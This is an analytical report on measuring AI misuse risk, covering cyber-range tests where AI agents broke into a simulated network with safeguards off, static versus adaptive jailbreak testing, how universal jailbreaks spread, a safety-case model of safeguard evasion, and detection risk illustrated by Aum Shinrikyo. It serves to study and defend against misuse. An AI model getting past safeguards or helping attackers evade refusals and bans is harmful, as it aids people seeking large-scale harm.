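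On 1 December 2026 the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* reported results from a much harder range called Zero Energy, which represents a company doing sensitive commercial research. The range had stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, broke in on every completed run, while an older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never did.

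| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

These times and costs come from Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*. The five hours in the title refer to the fastest run, which cost about $50. The two Astra models had the same completion rate, but the newer one was almost three times as fast and cost less than half as much. With a 24-hour limit, at least half of the newer model's runs would have succeeded, but fewer than half of the older model's. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, a larger computing budget or different instructions.

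The test conditions made the task easier in some ways and harder in others. The institute switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't show what a member of the public could do with them. A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than intended. They had no login details, but they effectively started with a foothold in the network. The range had automated security controls but no defenders responding to the attack. It was also smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users, which, as Thesis9 points out, gave the models fewer ways in but less to search through. The models had no internet access, which a real attacker would have.

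Like RAND's retest, the range had no human control group, so it is better evidence of what an attacker could get from the best tool with its safeguards off than of how much the tool adds to a particular person's abilities. Even so, a trial in which people used GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, would have provided little evidence about what an attacker could do with GPT-6.2 Astra four months later.

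Researchers can also underestimate a model by testing it with only one set of software tools. Lukošiūtė and Swanda point out that attackers might build a better set around the same model. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their laboratory result as a worst case, partly because specialised biology tools or laboratory automation could make the same chatbots more useful.

A trial can also overestimate the danger of a new model because attackers can choose other tools. Suppose an attacker has a 2% chance of success with the internet alone, 12% with a model that is already freely available, and 20% with a new one. A trial that compares the new model with the internet would show an uplift of 18 percentage points. But the attacker would have used the older model anyway, so releasing the new one adds only 8 points. If safeguards cut the attacker's chance with the new model to 10%, its release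 would add nothing, because the attacker would stay with the older model. To measure what a particular release adds, rather than what AI adds in general, researchers would have to give the control group the best tools that attackers already have, not just the internet.

Attackers don't always adopt the most advanced method. Lukošiūtė and Swanda cite a decade of academic work on tiny, carefully calculated changes to images that fool computer vision systems, but they found no documented case of criminals using the main technique to do harm. People who want to defeat a camera usually do something simpler, such as wearing a mask. Lukošiūtė and Swanda expect attackers to adopt an AI tool when it saves money, lets them attack more targets, needs little skill or helps them get past defences. An agent that costs less than $20 and needs no cybersecurity knowledge from its user meets at least two of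 those conditions.

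## Attackers adapt to safeguards

A refusal ends some attempts at misuse but only delays others. An attacker has more reason than a volunteer to ask again, look for a gap in the safeguards, or copy someone who has found one. Developers, in turn, close the gaps they learn about.

### Fixed attacks and attackers who respond

In a static test, researchers send a model a fixed list of attacks and count how many succeed. In an adaptive test, the attacker sees the model's answers and adjusts the next attack. Safeguards that stop most fixed attacks fail far more often against adaptive ones.

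SiliconANGLE (2026) describes a Cisco study that compared attacks made in a single message with attacks carried out over a conversation. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the success rate rose from 2.7% for single messages to 24.7% for conversations. Against Google's Gemini 3 Pro, it rose from 18.1% to 73.4%. Anthropic's Claude models had the smallest gaps. The two tests also ranked the models differently, so a company that chose a model by its single-message score might not get the one that best resists attacks in a long conversation.

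Some of this increase would occur even if attackers learned nothing, because a conversation gives them more chances. If each try has a 2.7% chance of success, ten independent tries have a 24% chance of at least one success, which is close to the figure for GPT-5.4. Later tries would be more likely to succeed if attackers learned from the answers, and less likely if the safeguard became stricter after a suspicious message.

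Static scores also depend on which model the attacks were written for. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol refused only 5.8% of a fixed set of high-risk biology attacks, while the newer GPT-6 Astra refused 97.3%. OpenAI had used other AI models to write attacks that would defeat its earlier models, so it expected those models to score badly. The 5.8% therefore makes the older model look much worse than it is in ordinary use. The 97.3% could overstate Astra's resistance, since the attacks were aimed at its predecessors. OpenAI limited this problem by taking half of the attacks from a model it had not used in Astra's training, and Astra also did better than earlier models against adaptive attackers. The improvement is probably real, but an attacker who tailors requests to Astra may succeed more than 2.7% of the time. However, OpenAI ran these tests without the extra filters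 it uses in its products, which might block some of those requests.

OpenAI uses a stricter measure for adaptive tests. The model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of n attempts. If it had a 97.3% chance of resisting each attempt, independent of the others, it would pass 76% of the time with 10 attempts and 50% of the time with 25.

A developer can also fix a known attack without stopping the next one. OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of computing on AI chips to search for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. A jailbreak gets a model to give help it should refuse, and a universal one works for many requests without changes. The best one OpenAI found succeeded on 10% of a set of cyber tasks at first and on none after OpenAI improved the safeguards. Experts at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) also tested the model over several rounds, with OpenAI making repairs in response,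 but they found universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse in every round. The institute expects further testing to find more.

Static tests are cheap and easy to repeat, so they are useful for checking whether an old weakness has returned. They can also show what a person can get from a model with little effort. UK AISI's *An evaluation framework for AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime* reports more than 20,000 tests of 14 models on preset fraud tasks. Law enforcement experts helped write the scoring rules, and 88.5% of the answers scored low on whether a criminal could use them directly. Some tests included known ways of getting past refusals, but these made only a small difference. The institute still warns that determined people can exploit weaker safeguards.

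### One discovery can serve many attackers

An attacker who finds a way past a safeguard can share it with others. Suppose each person who looks for a universal jailbreak has a 1% chance of finding one in a month. A team of 10 testers then has about a 10% chance of finding at least one that month, while a group of 1,000 members of the public is almost certain to. If the person who finds it publishes it, everyone else only has to find the published version and copy it.

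Someone who publishes a jailbreak may not mean any harm. People look for jailbreaks out of curiosity, for prestige or for money, and they start as soon as a model is available. Shortly after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken it, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. Anthropic said it was not a real jailbreak. A false claim does little to help attackers directly, but it may encourage more people to try.

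Several layers of safeguards can stop many of the people who would get past one. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) analyses a ten-day public contest in which 217 active players tried to defeat AI safeguards. About 98% solved the introductory task, but only about 34% solved the final one, which had several defences. Some of the others may have stopped because they lost interest, not because they lacked the ability. About 74 people still solved the final task, and any of them could have told the others how, so safeguards that stop two-thirds of people working alone may stop very few once people can share solutions.

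### Safeguards in the two largest trials

The models in Active Site's trial ran without safety classifiers, whereas half of the AI users in RAND's trial met refusals. Aguirre and colleagues report that 40% of those who met refusals needed three or more follow-up messages, which made them less efficient. The AI group had about 78 people, so roughly 39 met a refusal and 16 needed at least three follow-ups.

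Classifiers therefore can't explain why Active Site found no clear increase in the share of people who finished. But the trial provides no evidence about how well the classifiers would have worked.

RAND's result includes the effect of refusals, so it doesn't show why uplift was small. A gain of 5 percentage points among technical participants could come from a model that had little to offer, or from a useful model that refused when its help mattered. Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by adding a third group that used the same models without safeguards.

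The effect of a refusal also depends on how persistent people are. Suppose a model always refuses at first, and each follow-up has a 30% chance of getting the answer. People who give up after one follow-up get 30% of the answers they want, while those who follow up as many as ten times get 97%. If a follow-up takes five minutes, someone who keeps going until they succeed spends about 17 minutes on average per answer. Losing an hour this way would use up an eighth of the time available in RAND's trial, but it hardly matters to someone with three months.

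RAND's figures could therefore make refusals look more effective than they would be against patient attackers. They could also make refusals look less effective than they would be if repeated follow-ups led the developer to ban the attacker's account. To work out how a safeguard affects an attacker, researchers need to know how much time it adds, how much time the attacker is willing to spend, and how long the same work would take without AI.

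### The safety case of Clymer and colleagues

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) shows how a developer could combine these quantities in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. The hypothetical developer has a model that would be dangerous without safeguards, and argues that the safeguards keep the expected harm from novices below a threshold. The paper defines a novice as someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000, and an attempt as at least two weeks of work towards causing large-scale harm.

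The developer starts with a set of harmful requests that experts consider representative of what an attacker would need. It then pays a red team to play the attacker and try to get these requests answered despite the safeguards. The team consists of contractors with a record of evading safeguards, who earn a wage and a bonus for success, and members of the public, who earn money only for requests they get answered. The contractors should not own shares in the company, because shareholders would gain from a release.

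The developer plots each member's evasion-cost curve, which shows how many requests they have got answered after a given amount of time spent evading safeguards. Each answer counts for between 0, for no help, and 1, for as much help as the model would give without safeguards. Partial scores matter because a safeguard may leave the attacker with weaker help. For example, when a classifier in Claude Fable 5 flags a cyber request, Anthropic has an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answer instead.

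The developer assesses account bans separately. If it banned the red team's accounts during the main test, members would spend much of their time getting new ones instead of looking for weaknesses. They therefore keep their accounts, and the developer tells them each time it would have banned one and adds a time penalty. A second red team measures how long it takes to regain access after a ban, and experts adjust that time to account for illegal methods the team can't use. If a member would have lost four accounts and regaining access takes three days each time, the developer adds 12 days to that member's curve. OpenAI did something similar in 2025, when it switched off enforcement and some safeguards so that UK AISI could examine the other parts of the system.

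The test needs a separate adjustment for repairs to the safeguards. In the example, the developer updates its safeguards every 24 hours to stop jailbreaks it has discovered. A red-team member with a working jailbreak could get answers to every request on the list in one afternoon, before any repair. Real attackers couldn't gain as much from this, because they also have to carry out the advice between requests. Clymer and colleagues assume that real attackers can use no more than three answers a day, so the test also triggers a repair after every three answers.

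To turn the curves into an estimate of risk, Clymer and colleagues compare three situations: no AI, AI without safeguards and AI with safeguards. An attacker who invests t days succeeds with probability p_none(t), p_pre(t) or p_post(t). If the attacker uses Q answers a day, r requests take r/Q days, and E(r) is the extra time needed to evade the safeguards for all of them. The central equation is

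p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

In other words, safeguards don't change how far a given set of answers gets the attacker. They only delay it.

Suppose an attacker needs 100 answers from an AI and uses 5 a day, so the work takes 20 days without safeguards. Suppose also that reaching the same chance of success without AI would take 60 days.

| | Days using answers | Days evading safeguards | Total | Days saved by AI |
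|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguards | 20 | 0 | 20 | 40 |
| Moderate safeguards | 20 | 30 | 50 | 10 |
| Strong safeguards | 20 | 50 | 70 | None |

The moderate safeguards remove three-quarters of the time saving. The strong ones remove all of it, and an attacker who insisted on using AI despite them would take 10 days longer than one who didn't.

The time saved matters only if it changes how many attackers succeed. Clymer and colleagues therefore ask experts to estimate how long attackers are willing to keep going, as a distribution f(t). With a attempts a year and damage D per success, the expected harm in each situation is

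R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

The integral is the average chance of success across attackers with different amounts of patience. Uplift is R with the safeguarded model minus R without AI. (The printed formula for the risk without AI contains p_pre, but the definitions call for p_none.)

Suppose there are 100 attempts a year, and each has a 10% chance of success if it lasts long enough and none otherwise. If everyone has the model without safeguards, an attempt must last 20 days. Sixty attackers would keep going that long, so 6 attempts succeed on average. With the moderate safeguards, an attempt must last 50 days, which 25 attackers would do, so 2.5 succeed. Without AI, it must last 60 days, which 20 attackers would do, so 2 succeed. The safeguards therefore cut the model's contribution from 4 extra successes a year to 0.5.

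That result depends heavily on how long attackers persist, which nobody has measured. If 40 of them persisted for 50 days instead of 25, there would be 4 successes with the moderate safeguards, and the model's contribution would be four times as large. A longer red-team test would measure the 30 days of evasion more accurately, but it would not show how long attackers persist.

### Testing the assumptions

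Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the model. They accept that some are false but argue that a developer can make each one cautious enough that any error overstates the risk.

One assumption is that the number of attempts is fixed. As in the earlier example of attackers whom AI draws in, a model that makes an attack look easier may lead more people to try. If releasing the safeguarded model led to another 100 attempts a year by people with the same patience and ability, 5 would succeed instead of 2.5, and the model's contribution would rise from 0.5 to 3 successes a year. A developer can allow for this by using a high value of a for the situation with AI, but red-team results don't show how high it should be.

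The model also treats attempts as independent, but sharing a jailbreak changes each attacker's chance of success. Suppose nine red-team members need 50 days to evade the safeguards and one needs 5, and the work itself takes 20 days with AI. If attackers resemble the red team, a tenth of them would finish in 25 days instead of the 60 they would need without AI. A developer who used the average evasion time of 45.5 days would get a total of 65.5 and conclude that AI no longer saves any time. If the fastest attacker shared the method, all of them could finish in 25 days.

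Clymer and colleagues avoid the problem with averages by treating E(r) as a random variable. They deal with sharing by keeping the red team working after the model's release and letting it search for and buy the same jailbreaks attackers could get. The estimate then falls when a new jailbreak spreads, provided the red team hears about it as soon as attackers do.

Another assumption is that attackers make the same requests, in the same order, as they would without safeguards. But they could ask the model for the help that is easiest to get and do the rest without it. Suppose that evading the strong safeguards in the table takes 5 days for the first 40 requests and 45 days for the other 60. An attacker who used AI only for the first 40 would spend 8 days on those requests, 5 days on evasion, and 36 days on the remaining work without AI. The total is 49 days, so AI still saves 11 days even though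 the equation implies that it saves none.

Some features of the red-team test make risk look too high instead. Red-team members can pick the easiest requests and make them in any order, while a real attacker usually needs one answer before the next is useful. They learn immediately how good an answer is, whereas a novice may spend a week acting on a wrong one. They are also meant to be better at evading safeguards than the average novice. But these features affect only how hard the safeguards seem to evade. The final estimate of risk could still be too low if it relies on a wrong guess about how many people will attempt an attack or how patient they will be.

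The model also assumes that AI affects risk only by changing how long an attempt takes, which leaves out attackers who could never succeed without AI. A developer could include them by setting p_none to zero for as long as they might keep trying, but then a delay would remove the uplift only if it lasted until they gave up.

Finally, Clymer and colleagues assume that large-scale harm takes at least two weeks and that extra requests in a day bring little benefit. Both assumptions are more plausible for laboratory work than for computer attacks. An agent like the one Sperisen and colleagues tested can carry out some attacks in less than an hour and can use far more than a few answers a day. Clymer and colleagues leave fast attacks as an open problem, since a developer might not be able to respond in time. They call their calculation "a toy model with highly uncertain parameters" and warn that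 an overly cautious version could burden companies with false alarms.

### What happens after a jailbreak spreads

Safeguards can fail suddenly, so Clymer and colleagues simulated a deployment in which a universal jailbreak becomes available to everyone. The simulated attackers began their attempts at random times. Once the jailbreak appeared, they all progressed as fast as they would have without safeguards. In the example, the risk took three months to exceed the developer's threshold. The developer had promised to repair the safeguards or restrict access within one month of seeing such a danger, so it had time to act.

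The delay arises because attackers still need time to finish their work after a jailbreak speeds it up. For example, an attacker who faces the moderate safeguards might be 20 days into a 50-day project when the jailbreak appears. If the time spent evading safeguards is spread evenly over the project, this attacker has made as much progress as someone without safeguards would make in 8 days. With the jailbreak, the remaining work takes 12 days, so the project ends on day 32 instead of day 50.

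Three months is not a general safety margin, because under the same numbers a newcomer who starts on the day of the jailbreak finishes in 20 days, before the one-month deadline for repairs. Whether that pushes the yearly risk over the threshold depends on how many people start and how dangerous each success is. Clymer and colleagues chose their figures to illustrate the method, and their simulation assumes that the jailbreak does not attract more attackers. If news of it did attract more, the risk would rise sooner and further.

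To meet the deadline, the developer also has to notice the problem. If attackers keep a jailbreak secret for two months and the developer needs another month to fix it, the full three months have passed. But private jailbreaks reach fewer people than published ones, so risk would probably rise more slowly in the meantime.

### How long experts need

In December 2025, UK AISI reported a 40-fold difference in the effort its experts needed to get past the safeguards of two models released six months apart, for certain kinds of malicious request. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) puts the times at about 10 minutes for the earlier level of protection and 7 hours for the later one. Developers had also protected some subjects much better than others. Davies, who leads the institute's red team, reported about 5 hours for biological misuse but only 10 minutes for other harmful content.

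More recent results are similar. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the team took about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the institute had also found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied. OpenAI says the institute often developed jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 within hours. These jailbreaks appeared to leave the model's hacking ability intact, so an attacker using one would lose little of the model's help.

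Outsiders would probably need longer than UK AISI's experts to find a jailbreak for GPT-5.6, because they have less information. The experts could read the reasoning of the program that monitors conversations, see the exact wording of OpenAI's policies and find out immediately how the classifiers had labelled a request. But only the person who discovers a jailbreak has to put in that time, so the experts' hours are closer to the time needed to discover one than to the time each attacker needs.

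If an expert takes 7 hours to find a jailbreak that works for all 100 requests in the earlier example, evasion adds about a day, so the attacker finishes in 21 days and AI still saves 39. A novice who needs 20 times as long would spend 140 hours, or 17.5 working days, and AI would save 22.5. But if the developer noticed and closed each jailbreak after 20 requests, the novice would have to find five, which would take 87.5 days, and AI would save nothing. So a safeguard that holds for only a few hours against experts can still be effective if the developer repairs it quickly and attackers can't get new jailbreaks from someone else.

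FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, measures how much money it takes to evade a model's safeguards. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports tests of four leading models, covering chemical, biological and cyber attacks. Testers got past the safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each, but did not get past those of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. UK AISI had found jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 Sol in every round of its own testing, but it had privileged access, and OpenAI had worked to block the specific jailbreaks it reported. FAR.AI's testers failed only with the methods and budget they had, so their result gives a minimum cost for evading the two stronger models' safeguards. An attacker could also switch to one of the weaker models.

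Other tests in 2026 also found no serious failure. Anthropic reported no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Claude Fable 5.1. OpenAI reported that four private organisations tested GPT-6 Astra before its release and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, even though they could see which safeguards had blocked each request. These results are encouraging for the newest models, but they don't show that later attackers will also fail, since UK AISI had found vulnerabilities in every system it had tested up to the end of 2025.

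### Blocked and banned users

Some attackers succeed without a universal jailbreak, because refusals depend on recognising a harmful purpose. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a request to check software for weaknesses could come from its owner or from someone planning to break in. Safeguards can therefore block defenders and let through attackers who conceal their aims. As an example of refusals failing, the paper cites an attack that Anthropic reported in 2025.

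Developers also plan for people who come back after a refusal or a ban. The threat model for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's description of the misuse it is trying to prevent, includes repeated attempts, harmful work spread over several accounts, and attackers who take over the accounts of verified users. OpenAI therefore assesses cyber risk across whole operations as well as in single conversations. Someone whose requests each look harmless could pass every test that examines requests one at a time.

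OpenAI responds to suspicious accounts gradually. It may add monitoring, make the model refuse more, restrict access to advanced capabilities, or suspend or ban the user. A milder restriction harms an innocent user less than a ban, which matters because security researchers often make the same requests as attackers. But it may leave a real attacker with some useful help and more time to learn what triggers the safeguards.

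These measures show what OpenAI expects attackers to do, but not how often banned users return or how long it takes them. Both figures would be especially useful for the safety case's separate assessment of bans. If returning takes an hour, a ban causes almost no delay. If it takes a week, six bans add 42 days, which in the worked example is enough to cancel out all the time AI would have saved. A single ban would be enough to stop some people, if they feared that the company had reported them to the police.

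## Detection, secrecy and legal risk

An attacker has reason to fear the police long before an AI company bans their account. Someone planning serious harm may have to buy from suppliers who ask how the materials will be used, work somewhere that neighbours won't notice, and decide which partners to trust. Asking a specialist a question can reveal the plan, and an attacker who is discovered can go to prison.

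A simulated task removes the need for secrecy and the risks of detection and prosecution. Active Site's participants took their materials from an inventory, nobody was watching RAND's practice systems for intruders, and no volunteer in either trial risked arrest. Trials therefore mostly overstate how often attackers would succeed. In real life, the police would catch some people who can finish the task in a laboratory, and others would give up or never start.

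A trial with no risk of detection overstates success both with and without AI. The effect on uplift is harder to predict, because AI may change how much of an attack other people can see.

### Exposed steps

A step is exposed if someone outside the plot could notice it and raise the alarm. Ordering equipment is one example, and asking a specialist for advice is another. If each exposed step has an independent chance d of discovery, an attacker who takes k of them goes unnoticed with probability

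P(unseen) = (1 − d)^k

An attacker who takes 50 exposed steps, each with a 2% risk of detection, has a 36% chance of going unnoticed (0.98^50). If the attacker can ask a chatbot instead of other people, AI might replace 20 of those steps, and the remaining 30 would give a 55% chance. But AI providers keep logs, and a suspicious conversation may lead to a report. If AI replaces none of the steps and its logs add 20 exposed ones, the total is 70 and the chance falls to 24%.

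The attacker must also be able to do the work. Suppose 20% of people in a trial succeed without AI and 30% succeed with it. Multiplying those rates by the chance of going unnoticed gives the following results.

| | Success in the trial | Exposed steps | Chance of going unnoticed | Success in real life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 20% | 50 | 36% | 7.3% |
| AI that leaves exposure unchanged | 30% | 50 | 36% | 10.9% |
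| AI that replaces 20 exposed steps | 30% | 30 | 55% | 16.4% |
| AI whose logs add 20 exposed steps | 30% | 70 | 24% | 7.3% |

The trial shows an uplift of 10 percentage points, or a ratio of 1.5. In real life, the uplift is 3.6 points (a ratio of 1.5) if AI leaves exposure unchanged, 9.1 points (2.25) if it replaces exposed steps, and zero (1) if its logs add more. All three differences are smaller than the trial's, but a trial can also understate the difference. If AI gave no technical help, 20% would succeed in both arms and the trial would show no uplift. The same AI would still raise real success from 7.3% to 10.9% by replacing 20 exposed steps.

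Active Site's trial could not have detected this kind of help, because nobody in either arm could ask another person for advice.

In the model, every exposed step is equally risky, which is rarely true. If all the risk came from a single purchase with a 64% chance of discovery, the attacker would again have a 36% chance of going unnoticed, but AI that replaced 20 other steps would not reduce that risk. Discovery also doesn't always lead to action. If the authorities followed up only half of the discoveries, the effective risk per step would be 1%, and 61% of attackers would complete 50 steps without being stopped.

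Detection also affects who attempts an attack. In the earlier example of that decision, success was worth 100 to someone and an attempt cost 2. Suppose getting caught also costs them 10. Without AI, they have a 7.3% chance of success and a 64% chance of getting caught, so the expected result is 7.3 − 2 − 6.4 = −1.1, and they don't try. If AI replaces 20 exposed steps but they learn nothing from it, the expected result is 10.9 − 2 − 4.5 = 4.4, and they try. AI that adds exposed steps can deter an attempt, or lead attackers to avoid using it.

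### Secrecy in Aum Shinrikyo's weapons programme

Most evidence about how secrecy affects real attackers comes from groups that police caught. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995 and was willing to spend millions of dollars on weapons. Its biological attacks apparently harmed nobody, but its attacks with the nerve agent sarin in 1994 and 1995 killed 20 people and made thousands ill.

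In *Aum Shinrikyo*, Danzig, Sageman and colleagues (2011) used interviews with and letters from the cult's former leaders to find out how it had worked. Some of those leaders were on death row, according to *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, a summary by Bleek, who had worked on the early stages of the project.

Secrecy limited what Aum could obtain. Laboratories normally get bacteria from culture collections, but the cult mostly avoided these, apparently because investigators could have traced its orders after an attack. It relied on improvised sources instead, and Bleek thinks the most likely reason it failed is that it never obtained a dangerous strain. Avoiding this exposed step therefore probably reduced the cult's chance of making a working weapon. The exposed-steps model leaves out this trade-off because it simply multiplies a trial's success rate by the chance of going unnoticed. People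 who must hide may also do the technical work less well.

Fear of discovery also interrupted the work. In 1990 police arrested three of the cult's leaders for fraud in a land purchase, unaware that the cult was building a chemical weapons plant on the land. The cult took the arrests as a sign of a coming raid and dismantled its chemical and biological facilities. It did not revive the biological programme until 1992, although fear may not explain the whole delay. Global Security Newswire's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) reports that Danzig's team found police pursuit of the cult "remarkably lax", but that occasional police action still led the cult to shelve its weapons programmes several times. Danzig called paranoia "an important disruptive factor".

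About a dozen people close to Shoko Asahara, the leader of Aum Shinrikyo, carried out the cult's crimes themselves, and senior figures even drove the equipment trucks. Ordinary members helped to staff the facilities, often without knowing what they were for. This kept the number of potential informers low, but the inner circle often exaggerated the progress of its projects to win Asahara's favour. The cult went on to produce bacteria in bulk without evidence that they were dangerous. In Active Site's trial, by contrast, independent assessors judged the samples and had no reason to exaggerate. Rosenau (2001), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, also argues that the cult's paranoid and sometimes violent atmosphere was ill-suited to sound scientific judgement.

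Jacob Shapiro's book *The Terrorist's Dilemma* (2013) describes a conflict between security and control in covert groups. Leaders can't assume that their members will spend money honestly or attack the right targets. To keep control, they need messages, reports and accounts, which can lead the police to the group. If they communicate less to stay safe, they know less about what their members are doing. A volunteer who works alone in a trial for a university or a research company has no members to supervise and no need to hide from the police.

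AI could ease this conflict by reducing the number of people a plot needs. If each member has an independent 5% chance of informing the police, the chance that nobody does is 60% in a group of 10 and 86% in a group of 3. A trial of individuals would not measure this benefit, because its participants have no accomplices for AI to replace.

Aum's history can't show how much of its failure was due to secrecy. Bleek blames bungling at least as much as the difficulty of biological weapons, and thinks other obstacles would probably have stopped the cult even if it had obtained the right bacteria. The cult also avoided detection or punishment for much of what it did. When neighbours complained about a foul smell from one of its buildings, the police took samples, but nobody tested them until after the 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway. According to Bleek, the lack of consequences for earlier crimes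 emboldened the cult.

Some of an attacker's preparation may attract little attention. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (October 2026) that a lack of laboratory experience is a weak protection against misuse. They note that American universities and colleges awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedical science in 2022, and that amateurs work openly in community laboratories. Someone learning basic techniques would therefore not stand out, and treating every hour of practice as a chance of being discovered would exaggerate the risk.

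Jia and colleagues estimate that basic manual techniques take days to learn with supervision and weeks without it. The judgement needed to solve unfamiliar problems takes years to develop and often depends on a mentor. Secrecy is probably a greater handicap in developing this judgement, because a mentor is likely to ask what the work is for. If a chatbot could do part of the mentor's job, it would improve the work and remove some steps that risk detection, but a trial would measure only the first benefit.

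### Warning messages shown to real intruders

Fear of punishment stops some people from committing crimes and leads others to offend less often or more carefully. Criminologists call the second effect restrictive deterrence. *System Trespasser Behavior after Exposure to Warning Messages* (Howell, Maimon and colleagues, 2017) cites an earlier study of women who sold crack cocaine. They were more discreet than other dealers, which made them harder for the police to detect but also limited their number of customers.

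Researchers can test restrictive deterrence on real offenders with honeypots, which are computers set up to attract intruders and record what they do. *Restrictive Deterrent Effects of a Warning Banner in an Attacked Computer System* (Maimon, Alper and colleagues, 2014) reports two such experiments. Some of the computers displayed a legal warning after an intruder broke in, and others did not. The first experiment used 86 computers and recorded 1,058 intrusions, and the second used 502 and recorded 3,768. The first lasted 131 days and the second six months, according to the Crime and Justice Research Alliance, which publicises criminology research.

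The warning significantly shortened intrusions, but it did not make intruders leave immediately or make break-ins less frequent. It had less effect on the length of repeat intrusions on computers with a lot of bandwidth, possibly because a fast connection is more useful to an intruder and so worth more risk.

A shorter intrusion can do as much harm if the intruder works faster, so later experiments examined what intruders did once they got in. *The Effect of a Surveillance Banner in an Attacked Computer System* (2015) reports a randomised trial of a surveillance message at a large American university. In longer first intrusions, people who had seen the message were less likely to type any commands. The paper describes its results as "modest support" for restrictive deterrence. Another randomised experiment, *Illegal Roaming and File Manipulation on Target Computers*, used 300 internet addresses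 and 16 conditions. The Crime and Justice Research Alliance reports that warnings significantly affected how intruders moved around the system and changed file permissions.

The results from a Chinese university network were less encouraging. In a 2014 doctoral thesis, Hattie Jones, one of Howell's co-authors, compared the effects of no message, a moral appeal, a legal threat and a vague threat. The moral appeal had a deterrent effect, but intruders typed more commands after either threat.

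Howell and colleagues analysed the same data, from 295 honeypots. Intruders broke in 1,548 times but typed a command in only 478 of those break-ins. Of these 478, 132 were on computers with no message, 81 on computers with the moral appeal, 135 on those with the legal threat and 130 on those with the vague threat. If each group had about the same number of break-ins, the moral appeal reduced active intrusions by more than a third and the threats made almost no difference.

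Howell and colleagues tested whether a legal threat made intruders more cautious by checking how soon each one looked for signs of other users or activity on the system. Without a message, 66% did so in their first two commands, compared with 70% after the threat. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about −7 to 15 percentage points, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. Only one of 36 comparisons with the no-message group was statistically significant, and chance alone would produce about two.

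Howell and colleagues give several possible reasons for the weak result. Some intruders may not have understood the language of the warnings. The analysis also included only people who typed at least one command, so it left out anyone a warning had scared off. Comparisons of speed among people who finish a task have the same problem. The researchers also could not tell whether one person had broken into several computers and seen different messages.

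Warnings may work better before a person has committed to a crime. The 2021 *Factsheet Situational Cybercrime Prevention* from NSCR, a Dutch crime research institute, describes an experiment in which deterrent messages halved visits to a website offering "barely legal" pornography. The honeypot experiments, by contrast, tested warnings on people who had already broken in. In the studies outside computing that Howell and colleagues reviewed, warnings reduced unsafe driving and tax evasion but not prostitution, and may have encouraged pickpocketing by drawing attention to the opportunity.

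The honeypot experiments are good evidence that a threat can change how some real offenders behave, and that the change can be small. They don't provide a value of d for the exposed-steps model, because a message changes how likely intruders think they are to get caught, not their actual chance of being caught. Breaking into an unknown computer is also a much less serious crime than planning a biological attack, and many hackers doubt that the police can catch them. A threat could matter more to someone who thinks an arrest is likely and expects a long sentence.

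### Attackers who do not fear prison

Legal risk may mean little to someone who expects to die in an attack or considers the attack a duty. Howell and colleagues cite a study that found hackers are harder to deter when they hack for its own sake. If the most dangerous attackers are also the hardest to deter, a trial that leaves out the threat of prison can be nearly as informative about them.

But even someone who cares only about success, and doesn't fear prison, has a strong reason to hide until the attack, because being caught could stop it. In the earlier example, someone who attached no penalty to getting caught would have an expected gain of 7.3 − 2 = 5.3 without AI, so they would make an attempt when a more fearful person would not. They would still succeed only 7.3% of the time, compared with 20% in the trial. Aum's leaders believed the apocalypse was coming and wanted to hasten it,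 yet they avoided suppliers and dismantled their facilities when they expected a raid.

Keeping a project secret takes time, even if nobody is investigating it. Suppose a project takes 40 days in a laboratory trial without AI and 20 days with it. If precautions add 60 days in both cases, an attacker needs 100 days without AI and 80 with it, so AI cuts the total time by a fifth rather than by half. If AI also removed the need for 30 days of precautions, the attacker would finish in 50 days, half the time needed without AI.

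A delay may not prevent an attack. Aum returned to biological weapons after each interruption, which Danzig found "striking", and its chemical weapons eventually killed people. Delay is more useful against attackers with limited patience or money, or when it gives the police time to follow up a warning.

Some attackers face little risk of arrest, such as computer criminals in a country that doesn't prosecute them. If each exposed step has only a 0.1% chance of leading to an arrest, about 95% of attackers complete 50 such steps without being arrested. These attackers may still lose access if the victim notices them, which is why Sperisen and colleagues want cyber evaluations to include active defenders.

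### Why studies cannot recreate the risk

Researchers could add some detection risk to a trial, for instance by giving every order for materials a 2% chance of ending the participant's project and cancelling a bonus. This would simulate attempts that end because the attacker is discovered. But participants would probably still take more risks than an attacker who feared arrest, because losing a bonus is much less serious than going to prison.

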